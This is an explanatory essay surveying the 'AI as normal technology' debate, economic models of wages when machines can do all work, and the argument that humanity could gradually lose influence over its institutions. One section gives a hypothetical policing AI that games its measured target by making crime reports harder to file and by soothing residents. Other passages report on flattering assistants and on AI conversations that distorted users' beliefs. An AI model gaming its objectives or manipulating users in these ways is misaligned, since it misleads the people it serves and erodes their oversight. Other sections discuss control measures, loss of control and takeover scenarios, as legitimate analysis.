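User numbers can make adoption look further along than it is. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

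### Why electricity did little for factories at first

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected each machine to the shaft. Many owners who switched to electricity just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. They kept the shaft, the belts and the layout, and saved little.

The big gains came after engineers gave each machine its own electric motor. Machines no longer had to stand along a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work and build production lines. Workers had more freedom in how they did their jobs, so firms also had to hire and train people differently. Firms learned this by trial and error in one industry after another. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that the benefits took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics after Thomas Edison opened his first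 central power station.

An insurance company could make the same mistake as the early factory owners if it used AI to summarise claims but still sent every claim through five approvals. To gain more, it would have to decide which claims need human review and who is liable when AI gets one wrong.

The delay may be shorter for AI than it was for electricity. Offices that already run on software do not need new buildings, and AI can help plan the reorganisation. Firms can also sometimes avoid a bottleneck. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the example of Indian drug companies, which in the 1990s bypassed expensive Western research by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. Even so, changing the industry took them years of experiments and negotiations with regulators.

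### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, thanks to better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

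This test differs from the definition of superintelligence that compares AI with experts limited to 2010 technology. If the experts can also use the latest AI, an AI working alone surpasses them only where people have nothing to add.

In chess, a human partner can already hardly do better than follow the program's advice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be true of few real-world tasks. Most do not require superhuman speed, and in many, chance limits how well anyone can do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

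Since Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", AI has moved far ahead of people at proving theorems. This does not test either of their predictions, because proving a theorem does not involve chance, but it suggests that more intellectual work resembles chess than they expected.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of power also leads them to favor different policies from people who worry about superintelligence. Those people fear that more capable AI will gain power and that humans will then lose control of it, so they mostly try to ensure that a very powerful AI would still act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable AI from gaining so much power, by limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

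Some policies would help if AI becomes superintelligent but do harm if it is a normal technology, and others would do the reverse. Allowing only a few licensed companies to build advanced AI might make a superintelligence easier for governments to contain, but if AI is a normal technology, it would concentrate wealth and leave many services dependent on one model and its flaws. Making powerful models widely available would strengthen competition and give defenders better tools, but could release a system that nobody can control.

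Narayanan and Kapoor do not think probability estimates can settle the choice, because there are no similar past events to base them on. They would start with measures that help in either case, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They would also cautiously promote open models, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently.

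### Directing and checking AI as a job

Before the Industrial Revolution, most people did manual work. Today's factory workers spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and checking quality. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar change in office work, where a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI exactly what to do and keeping it under control.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect people to approve every action an AI system takes, since this would either slow the work down or lead people to approve actions without checking them. A company could instead audit its systems, give each one access only to what it needs, stop them automatically when something looks wrong, and make important actions reversible.

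Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will mostly keep AI under human control out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the market leader, while Cruise lost its licence and later closed. However, this incentive weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes. A company with very reliable AI could save money by removing its human supervisors, and only law or custom would then stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulation to reinforce human control, and they present their thesis partly as a recommendation about how people should treat AI.

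### Why software engineers still have jobs

Software engineering is a good early test of the thesis because AI is very capable at programming and few regulations slow its use. Early in 2026, some people at AI companies expected AI to replace engineers quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos that AI might be 6 to 12 months from doing most or all of engineers' work (Outlook Business, *Software Engineering Might be Obsolete Soon, ‘Agentic Engineering’ is the Future*). The creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, thought the job title could disappear by the end of the year (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*).

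By September, many teams had AI writing nearly all their code, but they still needed engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explain this by dividing the job into three layers:

- **Decide:** work out what users need and specify what to build
- **Execute:** design and write the code
- **Deliver:** test the result, fit it into existing systems, maintain it and answer for its failures

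AI has greatly reduced the time the middle layer takes, but the other two layers still require people who understand the software and the business. In a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%.

Amdahl's law gives a similar result. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) estimates that the middle layer, coding, was perhaps a third of the work. If coding now takes an eighth of the time, the whole job goes about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.5 times as fast. But this limit depends on AI's weakness at deciding and delivering. If AI also halved the time spent on those, instant coding would make the whole job three times as fast.

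People still have to supervise AI agents partly because the agents are unreliable. An agent with a 70% success rate might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, and a firm could safely give it those. But if it fails at random 30% of the time, it has only about a 3% chance of completing ten tasks in a row. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had improved by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

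Cheaper software may also increase demand for engineers, as it has in the past. A Federal Reserve study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that engineers' employment was still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have been without AI.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not learn the remaining human tasks as well, including managing other AI systems. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing these tasks and train models on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move on to harder decisions as AI takes over the easier ones, because a decision that any company can delegate to AI no longer gives anyone an advantage. This works only while people remain better at the harder decisions. They also argue that society can choose to keep people accountable, whatever AI can do. That argument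 survives further progress in AI, but it is no longer a forecast about what AI is unable to do.

### From automated tasks to faster progress

In a September 2026 note, Narayanan warned against reading Anthropic's figures on Claude's share of its research as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Several steps lie between delegating work and an explosion:

1. A researcher delegates a task to AI, such as running an experiment, and supervises it.
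2. AI does such tasks without supervision.
3. AI runs the whole research process, including the parts that nobody has defined as tasks.
4. The models improve faster as a result.
5. AI builds its own successors, and then perhaps improves explosively.

None of these steps guarantees the next. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks, and this would limit the pace of research. He therefore doubts that automating even 100% of tasks would cause a sudden jump. He also thinks this bottleneck is useful because it gives people regular chances to oversee the research.

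METR's November assessment of Anthropic weakens part of this argument because it suggests that AI can speed up progress considerably before it runs the whole research process. However, METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which Narayanan expects AI to master first.

A field as a whole may also not advance faster when each researcher produces more. *Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) describes a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially but scientific progress has slowed by most measures. AI could widen the gap if it makes papers easier to write without making breakthroughs easier, or if researchers who use the same models end up with similar ideas.

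A 2026 study in *Nature* by Hao and colleagues offers some evidence of this narrowing. Scientists who used AI wrote more papers, received more citations and were promoted sooner. But research that used AI also concentrated on a smaller set of topics, as *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* explains. The study does not show that AI caused the narrowing, since scientists in popular fields may have adopted AI sooner.

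AI has led to more mathematics papers and also to clear progress in the field, since it has settled famous problems that people had failed to solve. In fields without such agreed goals, it may be harder to tell whether more output means more progress.

### How the thesis looks at the end of 2026

People have taken up AI quickly. In September 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. This counts against any claim that habits alone will delay people's first use of AI by decades. The figure is weaker evidence against slow diffusion, because it does not show how much of their work people do with AI or whether employers have reorganised around it.

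Progress in AI itself has been faster than many sceptics expected. In 2025, AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which forecasters with strong records had given only a 2.3% chance in a 2022 tournament. In July 2026, Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that mark great scientific discoveries. He offered explanations for this, but called them hypotheses that still needed testing. The mathematical results of that autumn make his doubts much harder to defend.

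Forecasts of AI's social effects have a poorer record than forecasts of its technical progress. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, described how AI might develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society mostly got the direction of change wrong, and he has conceded this. His record supports their view that knowing what AI can do is not enough to predict its effects on society.

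The philosopher Dan Williams takes a similar position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), but stresses its limits. He describes a "superintelligence perspective", the view that in the next few years AI will automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. He prefers "responsible AI scepticism", which accepts that AI is advancing rapidly but doubts that all this will happen so fast. One of his reasons is that such extreme changes are rare, so claims that one is coming need unusually strong evidence.

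Williams knows of no decisive argument for this scepticism, so he thinks decision-makers have to allow that the superintelligence perspective may be right. He argues that the sceptics show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and social change more gradual. This describes Narayanan and Kapoor's position well, since they also expect AI to keep getting more capable and eventually transform the economy.

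### If AI improves quickly

Delays with causes outside AI would remain even if AI progressed very quickly. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Laws and organisations also take time to change, partly because people disagree about what the changes should be. Delays caused by AI's own weaknesses, such as unreliable results or poor judgement about what to build, would shrink as AI improved.

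Some effects do not depend on diffusion. AI has found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software this year, and one attacker with such a tool could do damage long before most firms had reorganised. AI companies can use a new model in their own research without waiting for outside customers. The thesis is therefore more convincing about the wider economy than about what a few skilled users could do. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military uses out of their analysis.

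Narayanan and Kapoor have become somewhat more cautious about recursive self-improvement. In 2025, they wrote that their argument applied "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". In July 2026, Narayanan said it held "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. But in his September note, he identified fully closed-loop self-improvement as the point where people could lose control, and suggested that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power.

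Narayanan and Kapoor's view would also be less plausible if AI clearly beat teams of trained forecasters at predicting elections, or if firms rapidly adopted AI for high-stakes decisions, which they had not seen happen by 2025. A rise in such use without proper supervision would be a further warning, but they say the data needed to detect one does not yet exist.

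## Wages when machines can do all the work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep the parts of each job that AI does badly. Some economists have modeled what would happen to pay if AI eventually did every part well. In the model that takes this assumption furthest, people can still work for a wage, but nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. By AGI, he means that computers can do every kind of economically valuable work if they have enough compute. This includes physical work, since computers can control machines, and is a much stronger condition than matching a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Neither assumption requires AI to improve itself.

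### Essential and supplementary work

Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. The economy cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more and more bottleneck work, or the value of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, food and shelter, moving goods, and advancing science. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, such as literature, hospitality, customer support and, he suspects, academic economics.

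In the long run, machines do at least some of every kind of essential work. If energy production depended on a fixed number of engineers while everything else grew, energy would become scarce, and the engineers' pay would rise until compute could do their work more cheaply. People can keep doing supplementary work because its value never rises enough to justify using compute instead.

This seems to conflict with the theory of comparative advantage, under which two countries gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. On that theory, people might specialise in some essential work and machines in the rest. Restrepo replies that full specialisation breaks down when one partner is much larger. The larger partner makes some of everything, and its costs then set the prices.

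### Why compute sets a ceiling on pay

For any one kind of work, the model has a simple equation:

X = L + Q ÷ α

*X* is the amount of work done, *L* is hours of human labour, *Q* is the compute devoted to the work, and α is the compute needed to replace one hour of labour. α is infinite for work that computers cannot do, and AGI makes it finite for all work.

Once machines do all the essential work, each extra unit of compute adds the same amount of output, *A*. An hour of labour saves α units of compute, so no employer will pay more for it than those units could produce:

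maximum hourly pay = A × α

Someone who can do several kinds of work should choose the one that would take the most compute to replace. In essential work, pay ends up equal to the cost of that compute, which is the upper limit on wages. In supplementary work that machines don't do, pay stays below that limit because enough people offer to do the work to keep wages down.

Suppose replacing an hour of someone's work costs $40 of compute, and that this cost falls fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed AI job. The most an employer would pay a person for that hour drops to $10 after one year and $2.50 after two. A worker who earns $25 an hour would be unaffected for the first four months, but would then have to accept less or move to work that is harder to replace.

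The wage ceiling eventually stops falling in real terms. In the model's final state, algorithms no longer improve, so replacing an hour of work takes a fixed amount of compute. Compute may still get cheaper in dollars, but machines now make everything, so goods get cheaper at the same rate. If the ceiling falls from $10 to $2.50 and prices also fall fourfold, a worker earning the ceiling wage can buy as much as before. The $40 example therefore describes the transition, when compute gets cheaper faster than the things workers buy. Wages in Hanson's economy of emulated workers also settle near the cost of hardware.

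### Why labour's share shrinks even if wages do not

If all work is essential, the economy's total output in the final state is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here *Q* is all the compute in the economy, and *H* is all human work, measured by the compute needed to replace it. Labour's share of income is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*). The number of people and their skills limit *H*, while *Q* keeps growing, so labour's share approaches zero.

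For example, suppose wages total 100 and compute earns 50 when automation is complete, and the stock of compute then doubles every year.

| Years after full automation | Total wages | Income from compute | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 1,600 | 6% |
| 10 | 100 | 51,200 | 0.2% |

Restrepo compares computers with brains. If a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, eight billion people perform 8 × 10²⁵, while he puts the total for all of today's computers at about 10²¹. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute doubles every seven months. If that pace continues, computers would match humanity's total in about nine and a half years, and within another four years labour's share could be 1% or less. This assumes that machines need as much computation as brains do for the same work.

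Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AGI:

1. Move 1% of all workers into a zone without AGI, where they produce what the same number of workers produced before it existed.
2. The rest of the economy loses the output those workers were adding, which in a competitive market equals their wages.
3. A competitive economy already uses its workers where they add most, so the move cannot raise total output. The workers must therefore already earn at least as much as they could produce in the zone.

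The argument concerns the total, so some workers could still lose badly. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. A real zone would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, but that would be little help to workers who own no land.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a stronger objection in *Discussion*. They point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and doubt that workers would gain from moving to full automation. The zone argument compares full automation with an economy in which computers do no work. Workers could earn more than in that economy and still lose much of what they have gained from earlier machines.

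### If compute is scarce or customers prefer people

Scarce compute protects wages. If a worker costs $25 an hour and the compute to replace that worker costs $40, the employer keeps the worker and uses the compute elsewhere. If the price of compute rose 30%, as it did in early 2026, the worker could earn up to $52 an hour, rather than $40, before replacement became cheaper.

Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of transition:

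- **Too little compute:** AI can do a task long before firms have enough compute to use it widely. They automate the tasks that need the least compute first, and workers move gradually to the others. Pay in an occupation may fall for a while and then recover, and total wages rise throughout.
- **Too few abilities:** Compute is plentiful, so firms automate a task as soon as AI can do it. Pay can jump up or down. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do earn a large premium, and lose it overnight when AI masters the last of them.

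Thompson and colleagues think compute could remain scarce for a long time, because chips are improving more slowly than before. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimated that people would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. If the cost fell by three quarters every year instead, it would drop as far in half the time.

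Customers' preference for people also raises the ceiling on wages. In Restrepo's model, the "human touch" makes α larger, so pay for such work can be high but still has a limit. He expects that enough compute could overcome almost any such preference. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks who would still insist on a human one.

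Thompson and colleagues answer with the example of professional athletes. People watch sport partly for the human struggle, so a machine that ran faster would not be a substitute at any price. Pay for this kind of work has no ceiling and can rise with customers' incomes. If people always spent a tenth of their income on services that had to come from other people, labour's share of income could never fall below about 10%. Labour's share could even rise, since people tend to spend a larger proportion of their income on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer.

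### Wages that rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a less reassuring result from similar assumptions. They treat wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, meaning machines, buildings and compute. They rank tasks by how much computation each requires, and machines take over the harder ones as computing improves.

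Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also pushes displaced workers into fewer and fewer tasks, which makes their labour less scarce. Labour earns more than capital as long as:

K ÷ Φ > L ÷ (1 − Φ)

*K* is capital, *L* is labour, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. The left side is the capital available for each automated task, and the right side is the labour available for each remaining task. In an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85% by the time machines can do 91%, so rising wages do not rule out a later collapse.

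The timing depends on whether human work has a limit to its difficulty. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | How quickly machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
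| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly and never all of them | Collapse, then start to rise again around year 9 |

After wages collapse in the two AGI cases, they stay flat while the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. With the values the simulations use for today's economy, wages settle at about 36% of their starting level.

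This is consistent with Restrepo's argument that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. In Korinek and Suh's model, pay is the same under full automation as with no automation, and higher under partial automation. Today's economy is partially automated, so workers' pay could fall a lot from its current level.

If production also depends on a material in fixed supply, wages eventually fall even if some tasks always remain for people. If machines also automate research, faster technological progress can make wages rise again after they collapse.

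### Tasks that hold back growth

In other models, a few stubborn human tasks limit the whole economy. Computers can invert matrices at great speed, as Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which extends an earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, they ask what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well and everything else stayed the same:

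output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of the economy's costs that went on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks rather than between labour and compute. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. With that value, if AI did infinitely well the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the economy, total output would rise by less than a fifth. With a σ of 0.75, output would more than triple, and with a σ of 1 it would be infinite.

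Wages depend on whether machines ever take over the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, output from the other 97% becomes so abundant that labour's share of income rises towards 100%. If machines eventually do everything, labour's share falls to zero, as in Restrepo's model. If the proportion of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, labour keeps a stable share of about 64%.

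Jones and Tonetti base their simulations on the history of automation in the United States. They estimate that if firms had stopped automating tasks in 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 will be only 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

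These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when. Using its answers, they estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1.

### Why the models disagree

Economists make different assumptions about how easily abundant work of one kind can make up for scarce work of another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that automating just 13% of tasks in every sector, including research, could lead to explosive growth. Their calculation leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, though they expect such bottlenecks to dampen growth unless machines take over new tasks quickly enough. Restrepo's model allows for bottlenecks, but he assumes that machines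 eventually clear all of them.

The models also differ in where compute comes from. When Restrepo lets AI do science as well, output grows at this rate:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

As in Jones's model of research, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows 20% a year, output grows 30% a year. Growth is fast but does not keep accelerating, because compute follows a preset path. Korinek and Suh let people invest part of the extra output in more capital, which then does more research, so growth can become explosive, and wages rise with it.

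Wages over the next decade or two probably depend most on whether AI learns to do most work before or after there is enough compute and other capital to make use of it. If AI learns first, displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks and pay collapses. If capital grows first, wages can keep rising for years while machines take over more of the work.

### Labour-market data at the end of 2026

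Employment figures do not yet rule out any of the outcomes. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, very few in a US labour force of roughly 170 million. Goldman also estimated that data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend.

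The unemployment rate is weak evidence for or against these theories. In the models of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh, pay adjusts until everyone who wants a job has one, so unemployment could be 4.0% even after wages had collapsed. In reality, a sudden loss of jobs would probably raise unemployment for a time, but slow adoption could delay that rise for years after AI was able to do the work.

Layoff figures depend on what companies choose to say. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or may stop hiring without laying anyone off.

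Call centres are a better test because AI can do much of the work. Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. These findings fit Restrepo's gradual transition, in which pay falls while workers move to other tasks. They also fit the early part of a bout of automation, and an economy with weak links, in which people move to work that machines cannot do.

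It may be a long time before more data of the same kind helps predict labour's eventual share of income. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern, their three scenarios look the same for the next 75 years, even though labour ends up with all income in one and none in another. If machines improve faster, the scenarios diverge sooner.

Labour's share of income would be more informative than unemployment, but it is also hard to interpret. In Jones and Tonetti's data for US private business, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, mostly before firms had any generative AI to use. A clearer sign would be the change in an occupation's pay after AI has taken over its last difficult task. Restrepo predicts pay will drop to the cost of the compute that could replace the workers.

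### Taxes, income and ownership of compute

If most income goes to compute, governments could tax that income and share it out. Restrepo suggests a universal income but does not propose a particular tax or rate. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues that the size of the tax needed depends on growth as well as on labour's share of income. It describes the problem of compensating workers as "surprisingly modest" if the economy grows by 5, 10 or 15% a year, even if AI displaces very many of them.

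The table illustrates this with an economy that starts with an income of 100, of which 60 is wages. Without AI, it would grow 2% a year and wages would reach 89 after 20 years. The last column shows what share of all other income the government would have to transfer to workers to bring their income up to 89.

| Annual growth with AI | Labour's share after 20 years | Total wages | Transfer needed |
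|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 45 | 43% |
| 5% | 30% | 80 | 5% |
| 10% | 30% | 202 | None |
| 10% | 1% | 7 | 12% |

The last row is closest to Restrepo's final state. Governments already collect much more than a 12% transfer would require, but workers would then depend on it for more than 90% of their income. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power and might use it to change how the economy distributes income.

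Restrepo also proposes treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. The payments would grow with the stock of compute. In the earlier example where compute doubles every year, a tenth of the income from compute after ten years would be about 51 times everyone's wages combined. Public ownership would give people a direct claim on this income, although a government could take the claim away. For the transition, he wants policies that help workers share the risk of sudden pay cuts, since nobody knows whose tasks AI will be able to do next.

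Governments could also slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this policy, wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all the output it could have had. It would then be far cheaper to let machines do the work and pay people from the proceeds.

Income would not replace everything people get from work. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, and that this makes people feel needed. In his AGI economy, losing half of all workers would hardly change living standards.

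## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

Taxes on compute could keep people comfortable after machines take over their work, but only if governments keep collecting and distributing the money. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that governments would. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people, and that they will depend on people less as AI improves. Humanity could then permanently lose influence over its own societies, even if AI never improves suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power.

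### How people could lose influence

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes, military service and attention.
2. AI can replace people in all these roles.
3. Competition rewards the firms and governments that hand over the most work and decisions to AI.
4. As institutions need people less, people find it harder to influence them.
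5. Losses in one sphere weaken people's defences in the others.

The first premise concerns two kinds of influence that people have over institutions. They use the first openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They have the second because institutions need them. A government that wants tax revenue and capable soldiers has a reason to educate its people and keep them healthy, even if it does not care about them. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey orders. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate the second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

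| Sphere | What it needs from people today | How AI could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers and customers | AI does the work and chooses suppliers and investments |
| State | Taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials | AI companies pay the taxes, machines keep order, and AI drafts and applies the law |
| Culture | People who create ideas and pass them on | AI writes, recommends and keeps people company |

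Culture is the least obvious case. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much harm it did to people.

Humans could lose influence over institutions without anyone wanting that to happen. If one company has staff approve every purchase and a rival's AI buys within seconds, the rival will probably win customers. The first company's managers then automate purchasing to stay in business. States face similar pressure from military rivals.

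The fifth premise is that the three spheres may not keep one another in check. Economic power can weaken the institutions meant to restrain it, as when the tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. *Memetic Capture* (2026) instead starts the spiral with culture. People form their political values through culture, so if AI distorts culture, voters may choose governments that regulate AI badly, which lets AI spread further.

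In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities, which Kulveit and colleagues think could end in extinction. Both outcomes involve more than heavy dependence on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have also lost any realistic way to regain their influence.

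### When AI pursues what is easy to measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an earlier version of this scenario in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). People can learn by trial and error which messages persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not whether electing that candidate would help create the society the voter wants. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap, because it lets people test enormous numbers of strategies against any goal they can measure quickly.

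Policing is one example of how people could gradually lose influence over an institution. Suppose a city instructs an AI system to reduce reported crime. At first it sends patrols to the right places. Later it finds that reports also fall when victims have more trouble filing them. The city notices and adds a survey of how safe residents feel, and the system learns to raise the scores with reassuring messages. People can correct such failures for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to correct, so they use another AI system to do it, and that system also works towards a measurable target.

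Christiano assumed that developers would fail to make AI pursue what people really want. Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence even if every system did what its user asked.

### A state that lives on automated firms

In a hypothetical country, the government collects 40 units a year in taxes, mostly on wages. Over twenty years, automated firms take over most of the work.

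| Source of revenue | Before automation | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 32 | 5 |
| Taxes on automated firms | 8 | 45 |
| Total | 40 | 50 |

In this scenario, the government has grown richer and pays everyone an income, but 90% of its revenue now comes from automated firms. Training more engineers used to raise future tax revenue, but building a power station for data centres now raises far more. Ministers still have to please voters, but they no longer have a budgetary reason to invest in people.

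A neighbouring country then lets AI approve building permits within minutes. The firms threaten to move there, so the government also lets AI approve permits, and later lets it draft the planning rules. The firms spend part of their profits on lobbying and supply the AI assistants that most people ask about politics. Automated police can contain any protest, and a general strike would stop almost nothing.

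Elections continue, and one year a party wins by promising to take these decisions back. A third of the firms leave, revenue falls from 50 to 35, and the government has to cut the payments its voters live on. The party's opponents promise to bring the firms back and win the next election. Every decision along the way was legal, and most made the country richer.

Public payments make up for lost wages, but they also make people dependent on the state just as it stops needing them. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of problem a shifted burden.

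Many countries would struggle to tax the profits from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI comes from a foreign company. In the model, profits worth 13.1% of the country's output go abroad in every period, and a levy on digital services raises only 3.7% of output. Moving the company's servers into the country makes almost no difference in the long run.

### Would loyal AI systems prevent it?

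In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose influence if AI were well aligned, meaning that it served its users' interests and told them the truth. People would still own the AI systems and receive the income from them. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask an honest AI where events were heading and agree to change course.

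Davidson thinks a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, or a small group gaining extreme power, is about ten times more likely than a gradual loss of human influence. In the imagined country, the firms' owners might keep control while everyone else lost it. Davidson accepts that this could happen without anyone plotting to seize power. For most citizens, this would be little better than a world in which nobody had control.

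Jan Kulveit replied that it matters whom the AI serves. A ministry's AI would probably serve the ministry, and the minister might end up approving whatever it proposed. If government AI instead obeyed the president personally, the president would have the power of a dictator, and citizens and officials would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not notice the problem and change the AI's goals. Kulveit's answer depends on large organisations already controlling their leaders more than the leaders control them, which is true of only some organisations.

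Loyal AI might also fail to resolve conflicts between the people it serves. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors gives the example of neighbouring states in an arms race, which might each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still not reach a deal. The co-author is unsure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Davidson expects cooperation to hold because the same states deal with one another repeatedly, so cheating brings retaliation. But a large enough military lead could make retaliation impossible, which would remove this reason to cooperate.

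Simulations give some support to the optimists. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes models in which delegating decisions to AI agents spread influence more equally and satisfied minorities more often. It also cites research in which delegation made people more selfish. Simple games with fixed rules are weak evidence of how rival states would behave.

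Customers may not choose honest AI even when they can. Davidson tried to make the best case for the argument by imagining about twenty leading AI companies, with hundreds of others adapting their models. In this scenario, people prefer assistants that flatter them, and warnings about the future make AI companies look bad, so fewer and fewer companies offer systems that give such warnings. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

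*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

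In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average. Such conversations also seem to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. The study suggests that developers who train AI on users' immediate approval could reward it for weakening users' judgement, but it does not show that anyone lost political influence.

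### Can owners and voters keep control?

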